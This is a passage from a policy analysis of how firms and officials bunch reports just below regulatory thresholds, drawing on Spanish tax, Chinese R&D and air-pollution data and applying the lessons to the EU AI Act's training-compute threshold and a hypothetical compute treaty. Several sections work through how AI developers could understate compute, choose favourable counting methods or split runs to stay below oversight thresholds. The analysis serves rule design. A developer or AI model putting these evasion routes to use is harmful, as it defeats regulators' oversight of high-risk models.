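|---|---|---|
| Firms produced less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hid sales | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hid sales, inflated material costs and hid some wages | Falls | Rises |
| What the accounts show | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The accounts fit the third explanation and are hard to explain by real cutbacks alone. A similar pattern could also appear if firms with large workforces found it harder to bunch. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this possibility because bunching was no weaker in sectors where firms had more employees. But that comparison is between only 16 sectors, so it can't rule out differences between firms in the same sector.

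#### More bunching where records are better

Bunching was strongest in sectors such as metal and equipment manufacturing, transport and specialised construction, which make less than 10 per cent of their sales to final consumers. The average reduction in reported turnover in these sectors was between €110,000 and €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels, which make more than 80 per cent of their sales to final consumers, the average reduction was only €60,000 to €70,000.

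A business customer records its purchases to claim tax back, so an auditor can compare its books with the seller's. A diner has no reason to keep the bill, so extra auditors are less of a threat to a restaurant than to a manufacturer. The restaurant therefore has less reason to stay below the threshold that brings them, even though it may well hide more of its sales. Bunching below the threshold measures how much firms want to stay there, and is a poor guide to which of them are honest.

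The Spanish case also shows that third-party records don't prevent false reporting by themselves. Firms on both sides of the threshold had to file details of their transactions with customers and suppliers. The tax authority's computers compared these automatically, but someone still had to follow up the discrepancies. Firms above the threshold reported taxable profits of about 6 per cent of turnover, compared with 5 per cent below it, and the gap persisted well away from the threshold. This suggests that many firms too far below the threshold to need to bunch were probably understating their profits too.

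For a firm at the threshold, that extra percentage point is about €60,000 of profit, or €19,500 in tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found it remarkable that firms did not bunch at another turnover limit, below which the tax rate was 30 per cent instead of 35. However, for most of the period the lower rate applied only to the first €90,121 of profit, so it saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year. Firms may have feared auditors more than tax rates, or they may just have responded to the larger sum.

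### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom programme favours firms above its threshold. A firm that spends a large enough share of its sales on research and development can pay corporate tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard rate, which has been 25 per cent since 2008. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*.

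| Annual sales (yuan) | Research share required | Rise in reported research spending near the line, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The tax break almost certainly caused the bunching, because the bunching moved when the rules changed. Before 2008 the requirement was 5 per cent for everyone, and firms bunched there. Afterwards, firms in each size group bunched only at their own group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms had shown no clear bunching while they had low tax rates anyway, but they began to bunch at 3 per cent once they lost those rates.

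The last column of the table shows evidence of relabelling. Chinese accounting rules treat research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. A firm can therefore reach its target by moving some of these costs into the research category. At the threshold for large firms, other administrative expenses fall by an amount equal to about a quarter of the research spending a firm needs to qualify.

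Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was relabelled. An earlier draft used a different measure and attributed 30 per cent of the increase in reported spending to relabelling, which would make most of the increase real. Both estimates depend on how one interprets the fall in administrative expenses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have shifted money from management to research, or begun to count research costs they had previously overlooked.

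They found no sign that firms understated their sales, which would also have raised the research share, or manipulated expenses outside the administrative category. China's tax authority keeps the invoices that firms exchange for value-added tax, so inventing a purchase is difficult. An invoice shows that a firm bought a computer, but not whether a researcher or an accountant uses it. Firms therefore manipulated the part of the return that the records didn't cover, as firms in Ecuador did when they offset revenue that officials could check with costs that officials couldn't.

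### Blue-sky days

A firm can choose its turnover fairly precisely, so a sharp cluster of accounts just below a threshold could be honest. Air pollution is harder to control because it depends partly on the weather, so a sharp cluster of pollution readings just below a threshold is much more suspicious.

China's cities reported a daily air pollution index, and a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the index did not exceed 100. The number of blue-sky days affected officials' careers. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic equipment received the full 20 points for air quality in an annual assessment if at least 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, none if fewer than 30 per cent were, and a proportional score in between. Between those limits, each additional blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point, so the annual score rose gradually, but there was a sharp cutoff at 100 every day.

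*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009, had already reported a jump in the index at the blue-sky limit. But the distribution of the index can jump even if every reading is reported honestly, because officials convert each pollutant's concentration into index points at a rate that changes at certain levels. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, avoided this problem by obtaining confidential concentration data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010.

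In their 2013 draft, Ghanem and Zhang estimated how common readings were immediately on either side of the limit in each city. A city that closes factories on bad days may have many readings somewhat below the limit, but changes in the wind should prevent a sharp drop right at the limit. If readings just inside the limit are much more common than readings just outside it, somebody has probably adjusted the figures. Ghanem and Zhang found this pattern in 61 cities, about 55 per cent of those tested, for PM10, the coarse particles responsible for most days that missed the limit. Chance alone would produce it in about five or six. They didn't find it for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day met the limit, so officials had little reason to alter those readings.

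Officials could lower a daily PM10 average without inventing numbers. The average needed only 12 hours of valid data, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Suppose the limit is 150 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air averages 120 in the cleaner half of the day and 200 in the dirtier half. The true average is 160, but the city can report various averages between 120 and 160 by choosing which hours to drop.

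Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that officials had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. These estimates cover only manipulation around the limit. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and there would be no step at the limit to detect.

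### When the monitors began reporting for themselves

China later replaced the local reports with automatic ones, which allowed a direct test of whether the old figures were too low. Cities joined the new network on different dates, mostly in 2013 and 2014, and their monitoring stations began sending readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

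Reported PM10 immediately jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch, and the increase lasted. The air does not seem to have changed, since satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The stations also kept the same PM10 equipment. Some cities might have timed the switch to hide earlier under-reporting, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in those that switched exactly on the official deadline. The new network also required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues calculate that this change alone doesn't explain the increase.

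This is stronger evidence of false reporting than any pile-up, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a distribution. It also suggests that the blue-sky studies detected only part of the false reporting, although they covered earlier years. Officials lowering a few readings to just under a limit would not produce an error as large as 35 micrograms.

The two methods give different results for which cities were worst. Ghanem and Zhang found the clearest steps in richer and more densely populated cities, whereas Greenstone and colleagues found the most under-reporting in poorer and more polluted ones. Perhaps officials in richer cities adjusted only the days that nearly qualified, while those in poorer cities lowered all their figures. But Ghanem and Zhang's ranking reflects the strength of the evidence for a step, not the step's size, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

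Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the air-quality thresholds after the switch to automatic monitors. Automation probably explains much of this, but China also introduced a new index with a stricter PM10 standard at about the same time, which changed what officials had to gain from a particular reading. Automatic monitors can't prevent every kind of manipulation. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of the sensors, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors.

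### Where to send the auditors

Most activities have no equivalent of an air monitor, so an authority has to rely on audits or change the threshold. In Spain, a firm could avoid the best auditors by reporting a low turnover. Firms bunched below the threshold in every year from 1995 to 2007, and the authority made no change to the threshold that would have reduced the bunching. China's programme instead audits firms on the favourable side of the threshold, which have to apply for the tax break and undergo a special audit. Local officials used to certify these firms alone, but national ministries have shared the responsibility since 2008.

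Between half and two-thirds of the large Chinese firms that could have moved up to the threshold did not. The audit may have deterred some of them, but firms also had to employ enough graduates and sell enough high-tech products. The relabelling that remained shows that an audit achieves little when the auditor can't easily tell one kind of expense from another.

An authority with few auditors could concentrate on firms that report just below a threshold. If it can audit 250 of 5,000 firms, choosing at random gives each firm a 5 per cent chance of an audit. If it chooses the 250 only from the 500 firms closest below the threshold, their chance rises to 50 per cent. Firms would then have a reason to report slightly lower figures to fall just outside that group, so the chance of an audit should fall gradually with distance from the threshold. None of the Spanish or Chinese studies tested audit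 rates that fall gradually in this way.

The other option is to remove the jump. In an article for the University of Warwick, Almunia proposes replacing Spain's threshold with enforcement that increases with a firm's size and complexity. In the factory example, suppose the £5,000 inspection fee rises steadily from zero at 80 tonnes to the full amount at 120. Hiding a tonne then saves £125 but costs £250, so no factory does it. But if hiding a tonne cost only £100, every factory between 80 and 130 tonnes would gain by reporting 80, and the pile-up would move to the bottom of the scale.

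Chen and colleagues reach a different conclusion for research subsidies. In their simulations, a tax credit that rises with each yuan of research works better than a notch if relabelling is difficult. If relabelling is easy, a notch can work better, because fewer firms claim the benefit and the authority can examine each one more closely. A gradual scale therefore makes most sense when an authority can easily check many reports. The measures that feed into the scale also have to be gradual. China's annual air-quality score was proportional over most of its range, but it counted days that either passed or failed, and cities manipulated the daily results.

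### How much a pile-up can prove

Bunching is easy to see in hundreds of thousands of tax returns. If a smooth curve predicts 4,000 reports just below the threshold and researchers count 7,000, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If the curve predicts four and they count seven, the excess is proportionally the same, but random variation would produce seven or more about one time in nine. With so few reports, researchers also couldn't fit a reliable curve. This is a serious obstacle to detecting bunching among AI models near the EU's compute threshold, because there are far fewer of them than Spanish firms.

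Even with plenty of data, the estimate depends on what researchers assume the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. The Spanish estimate is fairly robust, since other reasonable ways of fitting the curve give an average reduction of between €89,000 and €108,000. But the same accounts contain a smaller spike at €4.75 million, where many firms become liable for an external audit that costs €10,000 to €30,000 a year. A researcher who didn't know about that rule might attribute the spike to chance or to some other cause. A threshold that moves, as China's did in 2008, gives a much better test than a fixed one.

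Bunching also doesn't show which firms lowered their figures. In Spain, the excess of firms was spread between about €5.7 million and the threshold. The fitted curve implies that roughly 77 per cent of the firms in that range would have reported a figure there anyway. If an authority replaced every report in the range with an unfavourable default, it would penalise about three such firms for each one that had lowered its figure to avoid the threshold.

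## How the EU AI Act counts training compute and fills gaps in it

The EU's AI Act has a notch at 10^25 FLOP of training compute for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

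This is a rebuttable presumption about what a model can do, based on a figure the developer supplies. The Act has no similar presumption about the figure itself. If a developer gives no total, or gives one the authorities cannot confirm, the authorities have to investigate, because the Act sets no default figure.

### Above the line

*Article 52* of the Act gives the provider, usually the company that developed the model, two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate total compute before the main run begins. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold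 doesn't need to notify, but it should keep tracking its compute in case the total rises above it.

Providers whose models exceed the compute threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for evidence such as benchmark results. It doesn't accept safeguards as a reason, because the risk they address still exists.

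The presumption therefore works as a penalty default for information about capabilities. It should draw the most information from developers whose models exceed the compute threshold but are well behind the most capable ones. But the obligations continue while the Commission considers a developer's argument. The evidence is also hard to produce before training, when the notification is often due, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

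The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, its obligations count from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

*Article 101* of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can face these fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose these fines, demand documents, require safeguards and order a provider to withdraw its model.

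How well the fine deters false figures depends on the company's turnover. Suppose complying costs €5 million, and a company caught hiding compute pays the maximum fine and then has to comply anyway. If its turnover is below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, and hiding compute is cheaper on average than complying when the chance of detection is below 25 per cent. If its turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and hiding is cheaper only when the chance is below 1 per cent.

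The chance of detection is hard to judge. The European Commission says its AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the office has opened for whistleblowers. This channel may matter more than staff numbers, because a developer's employees know how many chips it ran and for how long.

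In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can use them to request access to a model's weights (the values learned in training) and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The rules contain one small penalty default. If a company claims that a document contains business secrets but doesn't support the claim in time, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. There is no comparable default for filling in a missing compute figure.

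### Chips and hours, or parameters and data

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran in seconds L, their peak speed H, and the average share of that speed they achieved U:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and the developer expects to achieve 35 per cent of that:

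10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The architecture-based method uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For a common kind of language model, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens also takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

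A small error in one assumption can move the hardware estimate across the threshold. In the example, the total reaches 10^25 if the chips achieve 39 per cent of their peak speed instead of 35 per cent. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The architecture formula has fewer uncertain inputs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent below a more detailed calculation.

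The two methods can also give different estimates. In a comparison of 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, and earlier research found differences of up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The Commission lets providers choose either method, so a provider that gets 1.2 × 10^25 from one and 8.6 × 10^24 from the other has some room to choose the second, if it can honestly defend that choice.

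Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, which would make a false total harder to construct. But their example of an implausible gap is more than a factor of ten, so a large understatement could pass this check. They also suggest combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. If the estimates are 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it. A conservative rule would use the higher estimate.

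Erben and colleagues do recommend a conservative estimate for one gap in the records. Chips perform more operations per second when they store numbers less precisely, and developers can't use logs to separate two tasks that run on the same chip at different precisions. In that case, Erben and colleagues would assume the lowest precision for everything. Halving the precision typically doubles the speed, so this could nearly double the estimate. A developer could avoid that by running the tasks on separate chips, which would also produce better records. The Commission did not include this rule in its guidelines.

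### What a reported 9 × 10^24 can mean

Providers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, the true total could therefore be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

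| Reported estimate | Lowest true total within the margin | Highest true total within the margin | Must the provider notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | No |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes |

The guidelines don't require a provider to round up an estimate just below the threshold or to use the top of its range. If they did, the notification duty would in effect start at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission also doesn't apply anything like the conservativeness factor that Kyoto reviewers used.

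The estimate must still reflect the developer's best judgement, so a developer can't simply pick the lowest figure in the range. It should also document its assumptions, and it must notify the Commission if the total later turns out to exceed 10^25. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Act itself refers to the amount of compute used, not to an estimate. But someone outside the company would struggle to distinguish a developer that expected 35 per cent utilisation from one that expected 40 and wrote down 35.

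The Commission may never see the figure of 9 × 10^24. A provider below the threshold normally records its compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Open-source developers don't have to draw up this documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk. If they estimate their compute at just below the threshold, they have no duty to notify the Commission and no legal duty to keep documentation that officials could use to check the estimate. The guidelines still expect them to document their assumptions.

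### What counts towards the total

A developer can also change its total by changing what it includes. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The developer may leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one.

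A developer may also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data is hard to distinguish from other public material. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for generating data. If it keeps the data private, its total is 1.05 × 10^25 and it must notify. If it publishes the data, the total is 8.5 × 10^24, though the model is the same. This resembles the Chinese firms' relabelling of ordinary expenses as research, except that the guidelines permit the developer's omission.

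| Item | European Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count it | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
| Building a new model from several existing ones | Count the compute behind all of them | Count only the largest, in some designs |
| Failed experiments | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Method | Provider's choice | Report both |

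Erben and colleagues want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They also admit that counting only the largest component could let a developer hide compute by combining many models of similar size, though they saw no evidence of developers doing this.

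Their approach builds on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so developers and researchers seem to agree on much of the basic measurement. They expect the disputes to continue as training methods change, because under any definition developers can gain from designs that satisfy its wording but avoid its purpose.

### A third of an unknown number

The guidelines do set a numerical default, but it applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with a legal threshold. The company must then compare its own compute with a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of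 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its compute exceeds 10^23.

| Original model | Its training compute | A third of the true figure | Default limit | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose model | 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times stricter |
| Systemic risk, designated by the Commission | 6 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | More lenient |
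| Systemic risk | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 times stricter |
| Systemic risk | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 times stricter |
| Systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 times stricter |

For any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a third of the actual training compute is higher than the default limit. A company that modifies a 10^26 FLOP model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP uses well under a third of the original compute. But if it doesn't know the original figure, the default limit applies, and the company becomes a provider that has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk obligations. The rule therefore works as a penalty default, though the Commission doesn't describe it as a way to obtain data.

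The default is harshest, relative to the true figure, for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It is lenient only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has designated a model whose compute is below that threshold. A company that modifies such a model is better off not knowing the model's training compute.

#### The modifier pays, but the developer knows

The original developer holds the data, but the penalty falls on the companies that modify its model, a split that also exists under the EU's carbon border charge. A developer that wants others to build on its model has some reason to publish the compute figure. One that competes with those companies may prefer to stay silent, because its silence imposes obligations on them and carries no penalty for the developer.

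The Commission should already have the developer's compute estimate for any model that crossed the compute threshold, because the notification has to include it. The default then penalises a company modifying that model for lacking a number that the regulator keeps confidential. The AI Office could avoid this by telling the company only whether its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A single answer would reveal little about the developer's total.

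Many companies can avoid the default without anyone's help. If the original developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the architecture formula gives a usable estimate. The default matters most for closed models, but companies usually modify these through the developer's service, without holding the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may decide who counts as the modifier, so in those cases the original developer may remain responsible.

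For now, few modifications come close to either limit. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage in making Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the default limit. The Commission calls the one-third rule mainly forward-looking. But companies are using more compute for later stages of training, and those stages took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model.

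The compute figure doesn't settle every case, because the legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this still requires a case-by-case assessment. A company that learns the original model's training compute therefore gains a strong argument but no guarantee.

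### Whether developers stay just below the line

The AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, and most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply. Their notifications are not public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but not each model's compute figure. A list of models above the compute threshold would also leave out those just below it, which are needed to check for bunching.

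Erben and colleagues say developers rarely publish training compute figures. They found that, among the companies with new reasoning models in early 2025, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

Researchers therefore rely on outside estimates, such as those of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. These estimates are uncertain. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have, so nearly two-fifths of the candidates were in doubt.

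The same uncertainty would hide any bunching at the 10^25 threshold. If an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that researchers place at 8 × 10^24 could have used anything from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. Such estimates could not be used to detect a developer that cut its total by 10 per cent to stay below the threshold, or one that used more than 10^25 and declared less.

There are also too few models to show reliably whether developers reduce their figures to stay below the threshold. Suppose that 100 models lie between 10^24 and 10^25, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about 11 of them would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the range in which the 30 per cent margin matters. If six more developers had reduced their figures to get into that range, researchers would count 17. Even with perfect data, chance alone would produce a count at least that high about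 one time in fourteen.

Even fewer frontier models fall in this range because training compute grows so quickly. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year. A leading developer whose last model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would probably use more than 2 × 10^25 for the next, and so pass the 10^25 threshold without training a model near it. Smaller developers and those that aim for efficiency have more reason to plan around the threshold, but the available figures are not enough to tell whether they do.

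Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, rather than looking for a cluster. Such a result could mean that the developer understated its compute or that it found a more efficient way to train, so the AI Office would have to investigate further. Cloud companies could supply better evidence, since they record how many chips a customer used and for how long. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments or from the companies themselves.

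### Moving the line to 10^26

The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and is legally required to do so when technology makes it necessary. It has not done so yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, changed other parts of the Act but left the threshold at 10^25.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because they think the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They were very unsure how many models exceed 10^25, and their forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A higher threshold would let the AI Office examine each model more closely, making it more likely to detect a false figure.

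California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Californian definition counts a developer's fine-tuning of an existing model towards the total. Unlike the EU guidelines, it offers no substitute figure for a developer that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model.

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run were 4 × 10^26, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25. They warn that leading developers could then choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. A company that announced a run of 8 × 10^26 would double it for everybody, including its own smaller models. Here a developer would gain by overstating its compute, which a rule that only guards against understatement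 would not prevent.

Any change to the threshold would at least give researchers a better test of bunching, as the 2008 change to China's research thresholds did. But researchers would need developers' own figures, including from those that never had to notify.

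## A conservative default in a compute treaty, worked through

As of December 2026, no treaty appears to set a threshold for training compute, but researchers have drafted several. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training run or to add later training and the compute used to run the finished model.

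The politics are unpromising. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow development of the most advanced models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provide the most detailed draft of a compute treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt work on AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs above 10^22, and leave smaller ones alone. Further training of existing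 models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. In a later version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

These thresholds are deliberately low. The main reason, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, is that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. A low threshold restricts more runs but gives developers no reason to keep better records, whereas a conservative default for doubtful declarations might give them one.

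### What the draft assumes when facts are missing

Under the draft, a country must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and include the code, the data and an estimate of total compute. Several clauses resolve doubts against the country or its developers.

| What is in doubt | What the draft provides | What displaces it |
|---|---|---|
| How to count operations in different number formats | The higher of two counts applies | Nothing |
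| Whether a chip still works | It counts as working | Certified destruction |
| The code or data behind a planned run | Officials may refuse the run | Sufficient access |
| The purpose of an unauthorised run above the limits | It counts as an attempt to build superintelligence | The draft names nothing |
| Whether chips are doing prohibited work | The owner must switch them off | Adequate verification |

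The rule on broken chips is a clear penalty default. A country that wants to shorten its list of chips has to let inspectors watch the destruction, so it can't move working chips to a secret site and report them as scrap. Switching off unverifiable chips is much harsher because it sets the default at zero, like the zero-quantity rule in American sales law. But the draft provides no figure to replace a doubtful estimate of training compute.

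*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closer to a numerical default, though for companies rather than states. Each company would log all its computing in chip-hours and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. Research would count as "capabilities" work, which Dean and Larsen want to reduce, unless it had minimal effect on what AI can do. A company with vague records of a project would presumably have to count it as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen argue that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

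### Five training runs

Suppose a treaty adopts the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and requires developers above it to accept inspections and safety tests. Each developer declares its training compute. The authority multiplies well-documented figures by 1.02 and poorly documented ones by 1.37, the lowest and highest factors that Kyoto reviewers applied to emissions in 2008 to 2012. The table shows the results for five honest developers. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

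| True compute | Well documented (× 1.02) | Poorly documented (× 1.37) | Effect of better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 6.9 | None, below the threshold either way |
| 8 | 8.2 | 11.0 | Moves the run below the threshold |
| 9.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | None, above the threshold either way |
| 11 | 11.2 | 15.1 | None, above the threshold either way |
| 30 | 30.6 | 41.1 | None, above the threshold either way |

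Better records help only the developer whose true compute is 8. They help when a run's true compute lies between about 7.3 (10/1.37) and 9.8 (10/1.02). If 100 runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10, about 13 would fall in that range. Under a threshold, a factor matters only if it moves a run across the threshold, whereas Kyoto's factors affected every adjusted source because each tonne had a price.

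The developer at 9.9 can document that it is below the threshold, but the factor of 1.02 still puts it above. It would probably train for 1 per cent less. The developer at 8 could also stay below the threshold without keeping records, by cutting its run by 9 per cent to just under 7.3. If keeping records costs more than those last few days of training are worth, the developer trains a slightly smaller model and the rule doesn't improve the data.

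The factor of 1.37 is also severe for training compute. Kyoto reviewers used it only for uncertainties above 100 per cent, whereas the two ways of estimating training compute usually agree to within a factor of two. Kyoto's factor for that much uncertainty was 1.21, which would raise the developer at 8 to only 9.7. That developer would stay below the threshold even without any records, so a more realistic factor would get less information from developers.

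### Declaring less to cancel the multiplier

The developer that used 11 is above the threshold however good its records are. But it can declare 7.2 and keep records too poor for anyone to disprove the figure. The authority multiplies 7.2 by 1.37, gets 9.9 and does not require inspections. If an honest developer used 7.5 and kept equally poor records, the authority would get 10.3 and require inspections. The developer that used 11 could also split its work into two runs of 5.5, each of which the authority would count as 7.5.

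Developers know the multiplier in advance, so they can divide the threshold by it. Without the multiplier, false declarations would bunch just below 10, as the turnover of Spanish firms did below €6 million. The multiplier would move the bunching to just below 7.3, perhaps with a smaller cluster below 9.8 from developers able to forge convincing records.

The multiplier does force a developer to tell a bigger lie. The developer at 11 has to understate its compute by about a third instead of a tenth. Under the EU's 30 per cent margin of error, it could defend a declaration of 9.9 as an honest estimate, but not one of 7.2. This should deter a developer that expects the true figure to come out later, for example through an employee, but it does little to deter other developers.

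Applying the default to figures that fail a check, as Kyoto reviewers did, would add no deterrent here. A developer caught hiding a run of 11 would be above the threshold whether the authority recorded 11 or 15.1, and an honest declaration would have had the same result. The treaty would need a separate penalty for false figures. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's governing council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, calling for sanctions or making a country give up AI hardware.

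### Counting chips and days

Kyoto reviewers calculated their own estimate and then multiplied it. A treaty authority could do the same with the hardware formula in the EU guidelines. The developer holds the utilisation records, but the authority might learn the number of chips, their running time and their peak speed from someone else. It could then assume that the chips ran at peak speed throughout, unless the developer produced logs showing otherwise.

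Suppose a developer uses 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Their peak capacity over that time is

2,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

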